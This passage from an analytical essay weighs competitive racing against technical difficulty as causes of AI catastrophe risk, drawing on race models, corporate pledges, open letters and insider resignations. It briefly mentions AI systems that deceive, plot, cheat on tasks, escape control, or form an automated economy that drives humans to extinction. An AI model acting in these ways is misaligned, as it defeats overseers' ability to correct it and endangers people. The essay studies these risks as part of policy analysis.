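With µ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams choose *s* = 0.5, so the risk is 0.5. Five teams choose *s* = 0.2, and the risk is 0.8. If the five teams dislike one another half as much (*e* = 0.5), they choose *s* = 0.4 and the risk falls to 0.6. A race with more teams is more dangerous because a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it would have won anyway, which seldom happens when it has many rivals. The advantage it gains by cutting precautions does not shrink in the same way.

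One conscientious team makes almost no difference to this result. If one of five teams takes full precautions while the others stay at 0.2, then under the model's assumptions the careful team wins about once in 15,000 races, and the risk of disaster remains at almost exactly 0.8. The leaders of a less careful team could have taken full precautions too, which is part of what blame requires, but doing so alone would barely have reduced the risk. This is the clearest argument for treating competition as a cause without a culprit, but it holds only if the teams can do nothing except race. Real developers can publish warnings, lobby for rules or negotiate with one another, and critics can reasonably blame them for not trying.

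Armstrong and colleagues suggested remedies that follow from the formula. Teams could merge, which lowers their number (*n*). They could also build trust, share discoveries or agree on common aims, which lowers the enmity between them (*e*). Researchers could favour approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage, although µ, which governs that advantage, depends largely on the technology.

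### When careful teams can fail

In the model, *s* = 1 means total safety. A team that takes every precaution cannot cause a disaster, so the danger must come from haste. Armstrong and colleagues knew that designing the precautions was a separate problem and deliberately left it out. In effect, they assumed that the technical-difficulty diagnosis was false so they could study the effects of competition alone.

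Adding one variable to the 2013 paper's equations brings technical difficulty back into the model, though the paper does not include this step. Let *d* be the probability that an AI causes a disaster even though its makers took every known precaution. An AI built with safety *s* then works with probability *s*(1 − *d*), and the risk of disaster is 1 − *s*(1 − *d*).

The teams choose the same level of safety as before. Winning instead of a rival is now worth *se*(1 − *d*), so the benefit of cutting safety by ε is ε*se*(1 − *d*)/µ, and the loss is ε(1 − *d*)/*n*. When the two are set equal, the factor 1 − *d* cancels, which leaves *s* = µ/(*en*). For five teams with µ = 1 and *e* = 1, *s* is still 0.2, and the risks are as follows.

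| Risk when fully careful (*d*) | Risk when five teams race | Added by racing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.08 |

If *d* is 0.1, racing turns a fairly safe project into a very dangerous one, and the race can reasonably be called the problem. If *d* is 0.9, racing raises the risk only from 0.9 to 0.98. Ending the race would then do little good, since even the most careful developer would probably fail. Supporters of the two diagnoses can therefore agree about how rivals behave and still reach opposite conclusions about what is mainly to blame, because they disagree about *d*.

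This *d*, which nobody has measured, is the chance of failure for the lone, unhurried developer in the earlier test. In 2011 Shulman and Armstrong thought it "very probable" that people could avoid the risks, given abundant time and a careful, centralised effort. That sounds like a low *d*, though abundant time might include time to discover new methods, which the test rules out. Yudkowsky's arguments imply a much higher *d*.

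The probability of success is a product, *s*(1 − *d*), so progress on either problem raises it more when the other problem is smaller. Reducing *d* from 0.9 to 0.1 raises the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.9 if a single careful team is building the AI, but only from 0.02 to 0.18 if five teams are racing, because most of the new safety methods go unused. Likewise, going from five racing teams to two lowers the risk of failure from 0.82 to 0.55 when *d* is 0.1, but only from 0.98 to 0.95 when *d* is 0.9. So someone who accepts one diagnosis still has good reason to support work on the other.

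The extended model simplifies a great deal. It gives every team the same *d* and leaves out the possibility that a race gives researchers less time to lower *d*. Like the original, it also assumes that somebody builds the AI. If *d* were 0.9, everyone might prefer that nobody built it, but neither version includes that option.

### What the racers know about one another

The 2013 paper's most surprising result, by its own account, concerned information. Suppose two teams know each other's capability. The weaker team can win only if its safety is below the leader's by more than the gap between their capabilities. If the leader's safety is *s* and the gap is Δ, the weaker team can either win with a success probability of just under *s* − Δ or let the leader win, which it values at *s*(1 − *e*). The leader is secure once these are equal, at *s* = Δ/*e*. A larger gap therefore lets the leader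 be more careful, and a close race forces it to be reckless.

Two random numbers between 0 and 1 are on average a third apart. With µ = 1 and *e* = 1, the leader's average safety is therefore one third and the risk is 0.67, compared with 0.5 when no team knows any team's capability. The risk is also 0.67 when each team knows only its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues called this an *information hazard*, meaning true information that does harm when it spreads, and wrote that "we'd be better off not knowing".

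In Armstrong and colleagues' model, risk was always lowest when teams knew no one's capability, including their own. Once teams knew their own capabilities, sharing them could raise or lower the risk. If enmity falls to 0.5 in the same two-team race, the formulas give a risk of 0.56 when each team knows only its own capability and 0.42 when both capabilities are public. They therefore suggested that teams might share more when capability mattered little and enmity was low, and keep more secret otherwise.

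The economists and political scientists Emery, Park and Trager (2022) found that the case for secrecy depended on the 2013 model's extreme assumption that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. In their preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, luck also plays a part, so a small lead gives only a somewhat better chance of winning. They argued that in real research a team with less computing power may still find a better algorithm.

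Publishing capabilities then leads rivals to compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but to cut more corners if they learn that they are close. Emery and colleagues found that the second effect is stronger only when a small lead nearly decides the race. When luck matters more, public information is often safer than private information. Their draft corrects only this comparison and leaves the other main results intact, including the finding that bitter rivalry increases the danger.

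They also questioned the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. A losing team may have a dangerous system too, and losers tend to have taken the most risks. If everyone's safety depends on the efforts of all the teams, each team is also tempted to leave safety work to the others. Both changes matter when applying the model to companies. A rule requiring companies to disclose their progress would look harmful under the 2013 assumptions but could well be useful if luck plays a large part in who comes first.

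### Promises to cooperate

By 2017 the teams in the race could be identified, and some of their leaders were discussing it in public. The *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) came out of a conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale dangers from technology. More than a thousand AI and robotics researchers signed them. The fifth of the 23 principles, "Race Avoidance", reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Under the tenth, designers should make sure that the goals of highly autonomous systems match human values. Signatories thus endorsed a response to each diagnosis without having to say which problem was worse.

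The fifth principle has no means of enforcement, and in the institute's own article about it, *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, Conn (2017) doubted that cooperation would be easy. The article quoted Elon Musk as saying that companies "kind of have to race" because a competitor will crush any that don't. Susan Craw, an AI professor, thought the principle would be difficult to police. The Partnership on AI, an early attempt at cooperation, was made up mostly of Western companies, and Conn also worried that companies in China and elsewhere were trying to catch up with them.

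Another of her interviewees, the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene, came closer to blame. He called cutting corners on safety "really just an act of selfishness", in which someone raises the danger to everybody for a private benefit. In Musk's account, companies have no real choice, so there is little to blame them for, whereas Greene described people who have a choice and make it badly. Neither man accused a particular company.

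OpenAI, a laboratory that Musk had helped to found, made a more specific promise in its 2018 Charter. The company aimed to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It was concerned that the last stage of this work could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI promised that if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

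In the 2013 model's terms, this is a promise to merge two teams when the race is most dangerous, which would reduce both the number of racers and the enmity between them. But OpenAI kept the right to judge which rivals deserved help and left the details to separate agreements. The Charter also committed the company to stay "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", on the grounds that safety advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. OpenAI therefore planned to remain near the front of the race it feared, much as MIRI had once hoped to build a safe machine before anyone else.

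OpenAI later presented the pledge as a restraint on itself. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists it alongside a cap on investors' profits, as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a new statement, *Our principles*, which does not mention stepping aside for a rival, according to a press report, Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

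### Companies that would rather be careful

Three OpenAI employees tried to explain why promises of this kind are hard to keep. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) applied the theory of collective action problems to AI companies. Each company would like all of them to be careful, but a company that is careful alone falls behind. When one cuts its spending on safety to go faster, the others have a reason to do the same. They end up in roughly the positions they would have held anyway, but with more dangerous products.

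Drug companies also gain by being first, so Askell and colleagues asked why they do not race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible answer was that customers, courts and regulators make unsafe drugs expensive to sell. All three are weaker in AI. Customers cannot tell how safe a complex model is. A disaster could harm people who never bought the product, and cost more than the company could pay in damages. Regulators would need to understand the technology in detail, and a company that disliked one country's rules could move to another.

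In this account, technical difficulty also makes racing worse. Since nobody can reliably measure how dangerous a neural network is, a company may overestimate the safety of its system and spend too little on precautions without deciding to take a risk. Companies would find it easier to resist the pressure to hurry if they could see how much safety they were giving up. A formula with one variable for difficulty and another for racing therefore makes the two causes look easier to separate than they are.

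Askell and colleagues did not claim that a damaging race was certain. Companies that enter a market late can learn from the pioneers' mistakes and copy their research, and in many industries they may do better than the pioneers. If the same is true in AI, companies have less reason to sacrifice safety for speed. Askell and colleagues analyzed more pessimistic cases, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage. They also did not object to competition in itself. A price war, for example, is a collective action problem for the companies involved, but it benefits their customers.

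The argument depends on Askell and colleagues' belief that many AI companies would prefer to develop safer systems if their rivals did too. Their evidence was that companies had safety teams, had published principles and in some cases had called for regulation. That is weak evidence, because a company can do all of these things cheaply and for the sake of its reputation. If that belief was wrong, the public would still suffer from unsafe products, but the companies would be getting what they wanted rather than being trapped by competition, and it would be much easier to blame them.

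Askell and colleagues argued that companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust one another, when all would gain a lot from cooperation and lose a lot without it, when each would lose little by being careful alone, and when each would gain little by cheating. They recommended joint research on safety, more outside oversight and rewards for keeping to standards. They also wanted to correct harmful misconceptions about AI development. They often assumed in their analysis that companies care only about profit, but warned that this assumption can be self-fulfilling. Anyone who accepts that warning has a practical reason not to accuse companies of greed, whether or not the accusation is true.

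### Accident, misuse and structure

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, political scientists connected with Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, gave the most general version of this view in the same year. Most people who discussed AI risk then divided it into *accidents*, in which a system does something its makers did not intend, and *misuse*, in which somebody uses a system to do harm. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, so an investigator looks for a careless engineer or a malicious user and asks how that person could have behaved better.

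They added a third category, *structure*, meaning the incentives and surroundings that shape what everyone does. One of their examples is the First World War. According to one well-known interpretation, railway timetables forced European governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped start a war that few of them wanted. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that in many situations changing one person's behaviour would barely change the risk, just as one careful team barely changes it in a five-team race. It may be more useful to ask what conditions made a disaster likely than what triggered it, as with an avalanche on a steep slope.

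They applied the idea to a death in early 2018, when a self-driving car operated by Uber killed a person. Commentators at first blamed the car's "incredibly brittle" vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. The engineers feared that a brake that reacted too often would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing their unit.

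In this case, an adequate fix existed at the time and was already in the car, so haste and competition explain the death much better than technical difficulty does. Zwetsloot and Dafoe named the company, but they attributed the engineers' decision to market and career pressures. They proposed changing those pressures through regulation and legal liability. They thought this would be harder between countries, which have no common authority to impose such measures.

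Their agreement with Askell and colleagues is not independent confirmation, since Zwetsloot and Dafoe thanked Askell and Brundage for their ideas and OpenAI for institutional support. A small circle, some of whom worked for a company in the race, had settled on an explanation in which none of the racers was to blame. The explanation could still be right. The 2013 model had led to much the same conclusion without mentioning companies.

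The word "structural" also affects who seems to be at fault. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner accidents and still blame Boeing for them. "Structural", by contrast, suggested to him that no particular person or organisation had done wrong. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* adds that a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important would have vague boundaries. The choice of word matters for the Uber crash, where engineers switched off a brake that would have worked. A critic could call that decision wrongful without disputing any fact in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account.

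## 2021 to 2023: The laboratories are accused

By 2019, the researchers most worried about competition had a theory of how sensible companies could produce a disaster that none of them wanted, without anyone being to blame. By 2023, campaigners were accusing the frontier labs in open letters and newspaper essays. The theory had hardly changed, but some researchers had begun to doubt that competition constrained the companies as much as the theory implied, and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had made that competition visible to the public.

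### Disasters without a culprit

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction and no single person, company or machine is the cause. In the main one, rival firms sell software that helps managers run their companies. The software works so well that it replaces the managers, and companies that keep human ones fall behind. The automated companies trade with one another faster than people can follow, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Their goods are so cheap that regulators cannot show any harm to consumers. By the time people agree that something has gone wrong, they depend on these companies too much to stop them, and the companies use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

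Critch then varied the story. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, banks keep up by automating themselves and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the business and the strict governments relent. Each version ends in extinction. Critch called this kind of process *robust* and *agent-agnostic* because it tends towards the same result whoever carries out each step. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and he catches up. To keep him away from the restaurant, it may be easier to change the whole group's plans than to persuade him alone. Critch thought that correcting or closing one AI company might likewise fail to change the outcome.

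Critch gave two accounts of what caused the disaster. In one, many agents each played a part and none was mainly responsible. In the other, competitive pressure gradually pushed humans out. He thought these were compatible, like chemical and biological descriptions of the same body, but they suggest different remedies. The first suggests giving every agent a strong preference against human extinction, and the second suggests reducing the pressure, and Critch wanted to do both. His collaborator Thomas Krendl Gilbert, commenting as tkgilbert, recommended looking at monopolies, regulation and unions rather than at what particular firms do.

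Critch told the story to draw attention to competition, but it also depends on technical difficulty. Training has shaped the companies' software to be productive, but nobody can read the goals it pursues. If engineers could make each system serve its owners' real interests, those interests would presumably include staying alive. Critch could reply that, as with ordinary pollution, one company gains little by sparing the oxygen if the others do not. But the owners could use such capable and obedient machines to negotiate limits, and competition alone would lead to extinction only if they failed to do so.

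### Grace's case for slowing down

Katja Grace, a researcher who ran surveys of AI experts, thought her colleagues had given up on restraint too quickly. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) wrote that people around her had spent about fifteen years trying to design a godlike, perfectly good machine, yet dismissed persuading others not to build a dangerous one as hopelessly ambitious. They feared losing an arms race to China or to a less careful company. Some also thought that asking for slower progress would betray the researchers at AI companies, who were their friends and whose goodwill they needed. These friendships help explain why the movement had accused so few companies before.

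Grace answered that AI researchers "do not have a moral right to endanger the world". She wrote that if anyone deserved condemnation for betrayal, it was probably the people building machines that might plausibly destroy the world, or standing by while others built them. She was claiming that someone is acting wrongly, which is half of what blame requires.

The other half is the claim that they could act otherwise, which much of her essay supports. She listed valuable technologies that people had held back out of caution, including nuclear energy, human cloning and the genetic modification of babies. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. Profitable work can also wait a long time without any opposition. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody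 made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concluded that people make real choices about technology, and that economic forces constrain them less than many assume. She selected her examples, and few promised a lead as valuable as the one AI companies hoped for, but they count against the view that competition always overrides caution.

Grace also questioned whether AI was an arms race at all. In her model of an ordinary two-sided arms race, a side loses 1 unit by building weapons and takes 10 units from the other if it ends up better armed. Each side does better by building, whatever the other does. She then supposed that if either side builds AI, there is a 50 per cent chance that both lose everything, losing 10 units each. The average payoffs to one side are as follows.

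| | Rival builds | Rival does not build |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Do not build | −10 | 0 |

A side that builds alone loses 1 up front, then has equal chances of gaining 10 and losing 10. It loses 1 on average, so it would do better to stay out. If its rival is building, it loses 6 by joining in and 10 by staying out. Each side therefore does best by copying the other, and both can stop if they trust each other.

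The result depends on the probability of disaster, *p*. Building alone is worth 9 − 20*p*, which beats doing nothing only when *p* is below 0.45. Building alongside a rival is worth −1 − 10*p*, which beats the −10 for holding back while the rival builds only when *p* is below 0.9. Below 45 per cent the game is an arms race, and above 90 per cent nobody has a selfish reason to build. Grace made up the payoffs for illustration, so the exact thresholds mean little, but the pattern implies that competition excuses a company only if the danger is fairly low. An executive who believes that AI will probably kill everyone cannot say that self-interest forces him to build it whatever his rivals do.

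In a more elaborate model, Grace found that a player in the race could do best by putting all its effort into safety, even if unsafe AI had only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and the rival put no effort into safety. Half the benefit of the player's safety work passed to the rival, which made the rival's likely victory less dangerous. Grace admitted that her models were probably not very good, and offered only a tentative guess in favour of trying to slow AI down. *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (Grace, 2023) put the case against the arms-race comparison to a general audience, arguing that the AI itself might win the race.

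### Yudkowsky's list

In June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a long list of reasons to expect that the first very powerful AI would kill everyone. MIRI, the institute he founded, published a revised version in 2025. Most of the reasons develop his older argument that the makers of such a system have to get it right the first time, on what he now called the "first critical try". Engineers can experiment on weaker systems, but he expected some problems, such as deliberate deception, to appear only in stronger ones.

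Yudkowsky's claim was about existing methods, not about whether alignment is possible at all. He wrote that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. The test of a lone, unhurried developer also examines existing methods, and Yudkowsky came close to answering it directly. He thought humanity had to succeed on the first critical try and within a time limit, and he wrote that either constraint would be a terrible threat by historical standards even without the other.

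In Yudkowsky's account, competition sets the time limit. He expected that about two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. If Google's DeepMind looked inside its system, found it plotting and refused to run it, Facebook's AI researchers would destroy the world a little later. He concluded that restraint by the leading companies would only postpone the disaster unless progress in computing stopped everywhere. In the revised version, he accused the people involved of taking less care than ordinary bridge engineers, but he thought greater care would not be enough.

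Yudkowsky's main evidence that training fails to instil the intended goal came from human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but once those people became intelligent enough, they invented contraception. He gave this example great weight because it is the only known case of an optimising process producing general intelligence. But it is a single case, and developers, unlike natural selection, can to some extent inspect their systems, notice the problem and change the training. The dispute is over how far they can do so with a system that may be deceiving them.

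### The pause letter

Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI, launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-4, in March. Later that month the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) announced that Bengio, one of the most prominent researchers in the field, had also signed.

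One sentence of the letter contains both diagnoses. It criticizes a lack of planning and management, and describes AI labs as "locked in an out-of-control race" to develop and deploy more powerful systems, which "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control". The sentence does not indicate whether the race or the ignorance matters more. It could mean that the labs don't understand their systems because they are in a hurry, or that the hurry is dangerous because nobody knows how to understand the systems.

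The letter is also inconsistent about blame. Companies "locked in" a race may be unable to leave it, and no one directs an out-of-control race. The letter also names no one responsible when it says that proper planning "is not happening". But the next paragraph asks about propaganda, lost jobs and machines that might replace humanity, and then accuses: "Such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders." This objection is about power and has little to do with speed or technical skill, so it would apply even to a company that was unhurried and entirely successful at alignment.

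The Institute's letter also quotes OpenAI's statement that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training new systems, and to limit the growth of computing power. It then adds, "We agree. That point is now." The quotation shows that OpenAI had recognised the danger, which moves the story from inadvertence towards what Deborah Stone calls intent. OpenAI could answer that it had recognised a future need and disagreed only about when it would arise.

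The letter proposed to constrain companies through new regulators, audits, legal liability and the tracking of large computing facilities. It also proposed to fill the gaps in knowledge with public money for safety research and a shift of research towards systems that are easier to interpret. During the pause, labs and outside experts were supposed to agree on safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". If six months could produce such protocols, the necessary knowledge must already have been within reach, and haste was the main problem. However, the letter asked for at least six months, and for government to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly, so some signatories may have seen the pause as a first step towards a longer one.

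The labs did not pause. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Institute who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had never expected them to, and that executives had carried on because they were locked in a "race to the bottom". Although his letter was the most famous public complaint against the labs, he was giving the older explanation, which blames no one.

### Shutting it all down

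Yudkowsky did not sign the letter, which he thought asked for too little. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), his reply in *TIME* magazine on 29 March, argued that six months would not close the gap between what AI could do and what people knew about making it safe. AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its existing level of ability, and he thought making it safe could easily take half as long.

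He asked for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, a falling limit on the computing power used to train any system, and a willingness to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The ban would include governments and armies, which follows from the technical-difficulty diagnosis. If every builder would fail, exempting the public-spirited ones makes no sense. The same diagnosis also led him to reject the national race outright. He wrote that anyone who talked of arms races was a fool, and that China would have to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage.

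Yudkowsky still criticized the companies. In TIME, he quoted Nadella's boast about making Google dance and wrote that the head of Microsoft would not talk this way "in a sane world". He also described researchers who feared a catastrophe but kept working because they believed others would carry on without them. These passages make the companies look reckless, but the argument for a ban would still hold if they all became careful.

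His remedy had changed much more than his diagnosis. In 2001 he had dismissed Bill Joy's call to give up AI, and as late as June 2022 he wrote that people could not simply decide not to build it. According to a profile in TIME (2023), he had lost hope of making AI safe and decided to spend his time telling people not to make it. His demands changed between 2006 and 2023 because he had become more pessimistic about the same technical problem, not because he had come to blame the industry.

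Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people in the movement discuss strategy, disputed the article in both of the ways Benford and Snow describe. Some disputed its facts. One wrote that the plan made sense for someone who thought doom was 99 per cent likely, but was "absolutely insane" for anyone who put it below 20 per cent. Others worried that the article would damage the movement's credibility. One reader tested this by showing it to four friends who had no connection with AI. One friend could not see why a machine would want to kill everyone, but thought caution sensible because experts took the danger seriously. Another thought the article was overwrought, but found it intuitive that something powerful, poorly understood and changing fast was dangerous. Four people are very weak evidence, but neither of these two needed someone to blame in order to be worried.

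### An investor, two campaigners and a scientist

In April 2023 the *Financial Times* published Ian Hogarth's essay "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". Hogarth, who had invested in dozens of AI start-ups, included himself among the people who had helped the race along. He described a handful of companies running towards a finishing line without knowing what lay beyond it, and thought it wrong that they could make decisions affecting everyone on Earth without democratic oversight. He also reported that the companies had very few people working on alignment and that their progress on it was mostly cosmetic.

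Hogarth proposed a secure research site that he called "the Island". Governments would allow work on the most powerful systems only there, and nobody could sell the results until they were provably safe. This would end the commercial race and turn the thought experiment of a lone, unhurried developer into policy. But if existing methods cannot make such systems safe and the Island's researchers find no better ones, they could only refuse to release anything, and they would have to do so before a system escaped. Hogarth leaned towards blaming corporate racing, but his solution would work only if the remaining technical problem was manageable. The British government gave him a post in June.

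Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who had founded the Center for Humane Technology to campaign against the harms of social media, gave a talk called "The AI Dilemma" in San Francisco in March 2023 and then put it online. They offered three rules: a new technology creates new responsibilities, a technology that confers power starts a race, and a race without coordination ends in tragedy. As a precedent, they cited social media, where companies had competed for people's attention and unintentionally caused addiction and political division. They argued that companies were now competing to put chatbots into people's lives before anyone knew what the chatbots could do.

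Harris and Raskin described the same collective action problem as Askell and colleagues, but to people who already distrusted the companies involved. Their example was a chatbot that Snapchat had offered to its young users. Posing as a 13-year-old girl, Raskin told it about a trip with a man 18 years older, and it answered encouragingly. A company could have caught that fault with an afternoon of testing, so the case supports the corporate-racing diagnosis. Their argument about the larger danger relied on technical difficulty. They pointed to abilities that had appeared in language models without anyone programming them, and told the audience that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction from our inability to control AI.

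That figure came from a survey Grace led in 2022, and it is weaker than it sounded, because only about 17 per cent of the researchers she contacted replied and only some of those received the question about control. Harris and Raskin's remedy was also more modest than their statistic might suggest. They wanted companies to slow public releases of new systems while research continued. Slower releases would help with chatbots that give children bad advice, but would do little about a system that escaped from the laboratory before its release.

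Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023. He told the *New York Times* that Google had been a proper steward of the technology until Microsoft's new Bing threatened its search business, and that the companies were now in a competition that might be impossible to stop. He also said that companies should not build larger systems until they understood whether they could control them. He had once thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer did. One of his reasons was technical, that many copies of a digital system can learn different things and share them instantly, which people cannot do.

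Many readers took Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google as an accusation, but he wrote on Twitter the same day that he had left so that he could speak without considering how his words affected Google, and that the company had "acted very responsibly". He explained Google's behaviour as a forced response to a competitor's move and did not blame the company for it. He was less comfortable about his own part. He told the New York Times that he consoled himself with the normal excuse that if he had not done the work, somebody else would have. By calling it an excuse, he acknowledged the weakness of an argument that the companies also used.

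Critch also had reservations about the new tone, and in late May he called for "less vilification of OpenAI" in the title of a post. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT had given the movement a company to name, but naming OpenAI did not show that its rivals would have behaved differently in its place.

### A list of causes

In June 2023 Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks". They divided the sources of danger into four: people who use AI maliciously (an intentional cause), a race that pushes companies and states to hurry (environmental), organisations that cause accidents (accidental), and rogue AIs that escape human control (internal). The race and the rogue AIs correspond roughly to the diagnoses of corporate racing and technical difficulty, and the paper does not present either as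 the main one.

The third category improves on a choice between technical difficulty and racing alone. Hendrycks and colleagues discussed disasters such as that of the space shuttle Challenger to show that skilled people can fail without commercial competition. Managers may ignore a warning, or everyone may assume that somebody else has checked. The test of a lone, unhurried developer misses such failures because it assumes staff who want above all to get things right, and an organisation can prevent even those people from doing so. An AI company with this problem needs better procedures and outside inspection, and neither more time nor new science would be enough.

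A list also makes it easier to see how causes combine. In the earlier invented case of the coding model, the race brought the release forward, the company overruled its engineers, and the model had learned to cheat. Someone who insists on a single main cause has to argue about which of these to discount. With a list, an investigator can record all three and look for the one that would have been easiest to prevent. A list also suits a coalition, since people who disagree about the main danger can all find their own concern on it. The Center had gone further in May with a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It named no cause, so executives and their critics could both sign it.

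But a list of risks gives a policymaker little help in choosing between remedies. Suppose a legislator can pass one law, either to slow the companies down or to pay for alignment research. As in the extended version of the 2013 race model, the better choice depends on how often careful developers would fail. The importance of the "AI race" entry depends on that probability too, but the probability belongs to another entry, so "AI race" looks equally serious whether it is high or low. Hendrycks and colleagues did discuss how one risk can worsen another, but the legislator would also need estimates of how strong those effects are, which nobody had.

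Listing four sources of danger also weakens the blame placed on companies for racing. A company can agree that all four are real, fund research on rogue AI, improve its own procedures and keep racing. Critics who consider the race the main danger can call this an evasion. People who think even careful builders would fail may see the research as the most useful thing the company does, or may think, as Yudkowsky does, that it is no reason to let the company continue.

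## 2024 to 2026: Insiders accuse and executives agree

In 2023 most of the people accusing the frontier labs worked elsewhere. Over the next three years employees began making the accusation too, and by September 2026 the heads of several leading companies agreed with part of it. Insiders are well placed to say whether an adequate fix existed and who refused it, which outsiders seldom know. But most of those who spoke out gave reasons to distrust the companies and few examples of neglected safety work.

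### Leike and the missing computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI far more intelligent than people. In its announcement, the company presented the danger as a technical problem: "We don't have a solution for steering and controlling a potentially superintelligent AI". OpenAI promised to give the team, over four years, 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then.

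Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, announced his resignation on 17 May 2024, a few days after Sutskever announced his. OpenAI disbanded the team. In posts on X quoted in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024), Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time. As evidence, he said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power for its research.

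Four days later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it had never received anything close to the promised share. Executives had also routinely refused its requests for extra chips. According to one of the six or so people, OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20 per cent, so it could have meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent every year, or almost nothing until the fourth year. Five of them said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and the staff forced his return. Another said the team had lacked computing power from the beginning. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

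This is unusually specific evidence of neglect, and it concerns decisions by named executives. Leike criticized OpenAI's leadership. His complaint about products suggests commercial pressure, but he doesn't mention a rival in the posts that the two articles quote.

It is less clear what the missing chips would have achieved. The team had no known fix, only research that might have produced one. More computing power might have helped in the long run, but even as the only developer, OpenAI would still have failed with existing methods. Leike's case combines the two diagnoses because the problem was unsolved and OpenAI, which had publicly said so, gave the people working on it much less computing power than it had promised.

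Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and said the company needed to keep improving its safety work. Kahn noted that the approach they described emphasized testing models under development much more than theoretical work to make future models safe. The disagreement may therefore have been partly about which kind of research to fund.

### Incentives and secrecy

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar et al., 2024). They wrote that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and that the companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems and the weaknesses of their safeguards but have little obligation to tell governments and none to tell the public.

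The letter describes no particular case of neglect. The signatories said confidentiality agreements barred them from raising their concerns with anyone but the companies. Staff leaving OpenAI had signed agreements that let the company take back their shares if they criticised it, though Altman said it had never done so and would change the terms. Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and all four current employees signed anonymously. Their fear of retaliation is a good reason for the lack of detail, but readers still had to take the claim of neglect on trust.

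The letter doesn't mention an AI race, though people often count it as an attack on one. Hilton and colleagues blamed the profit motive and secrecy, so they demanded that companies make no agreements forbidding criticism, provide an anonymous way to report concerns, and not retaliate against people who go public when other channels fail. The profit motive doesn't depend on a race, because even a company with no competitors would save money by avoiding inspectors. But one signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, told the *New York Times* that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build AGI first.

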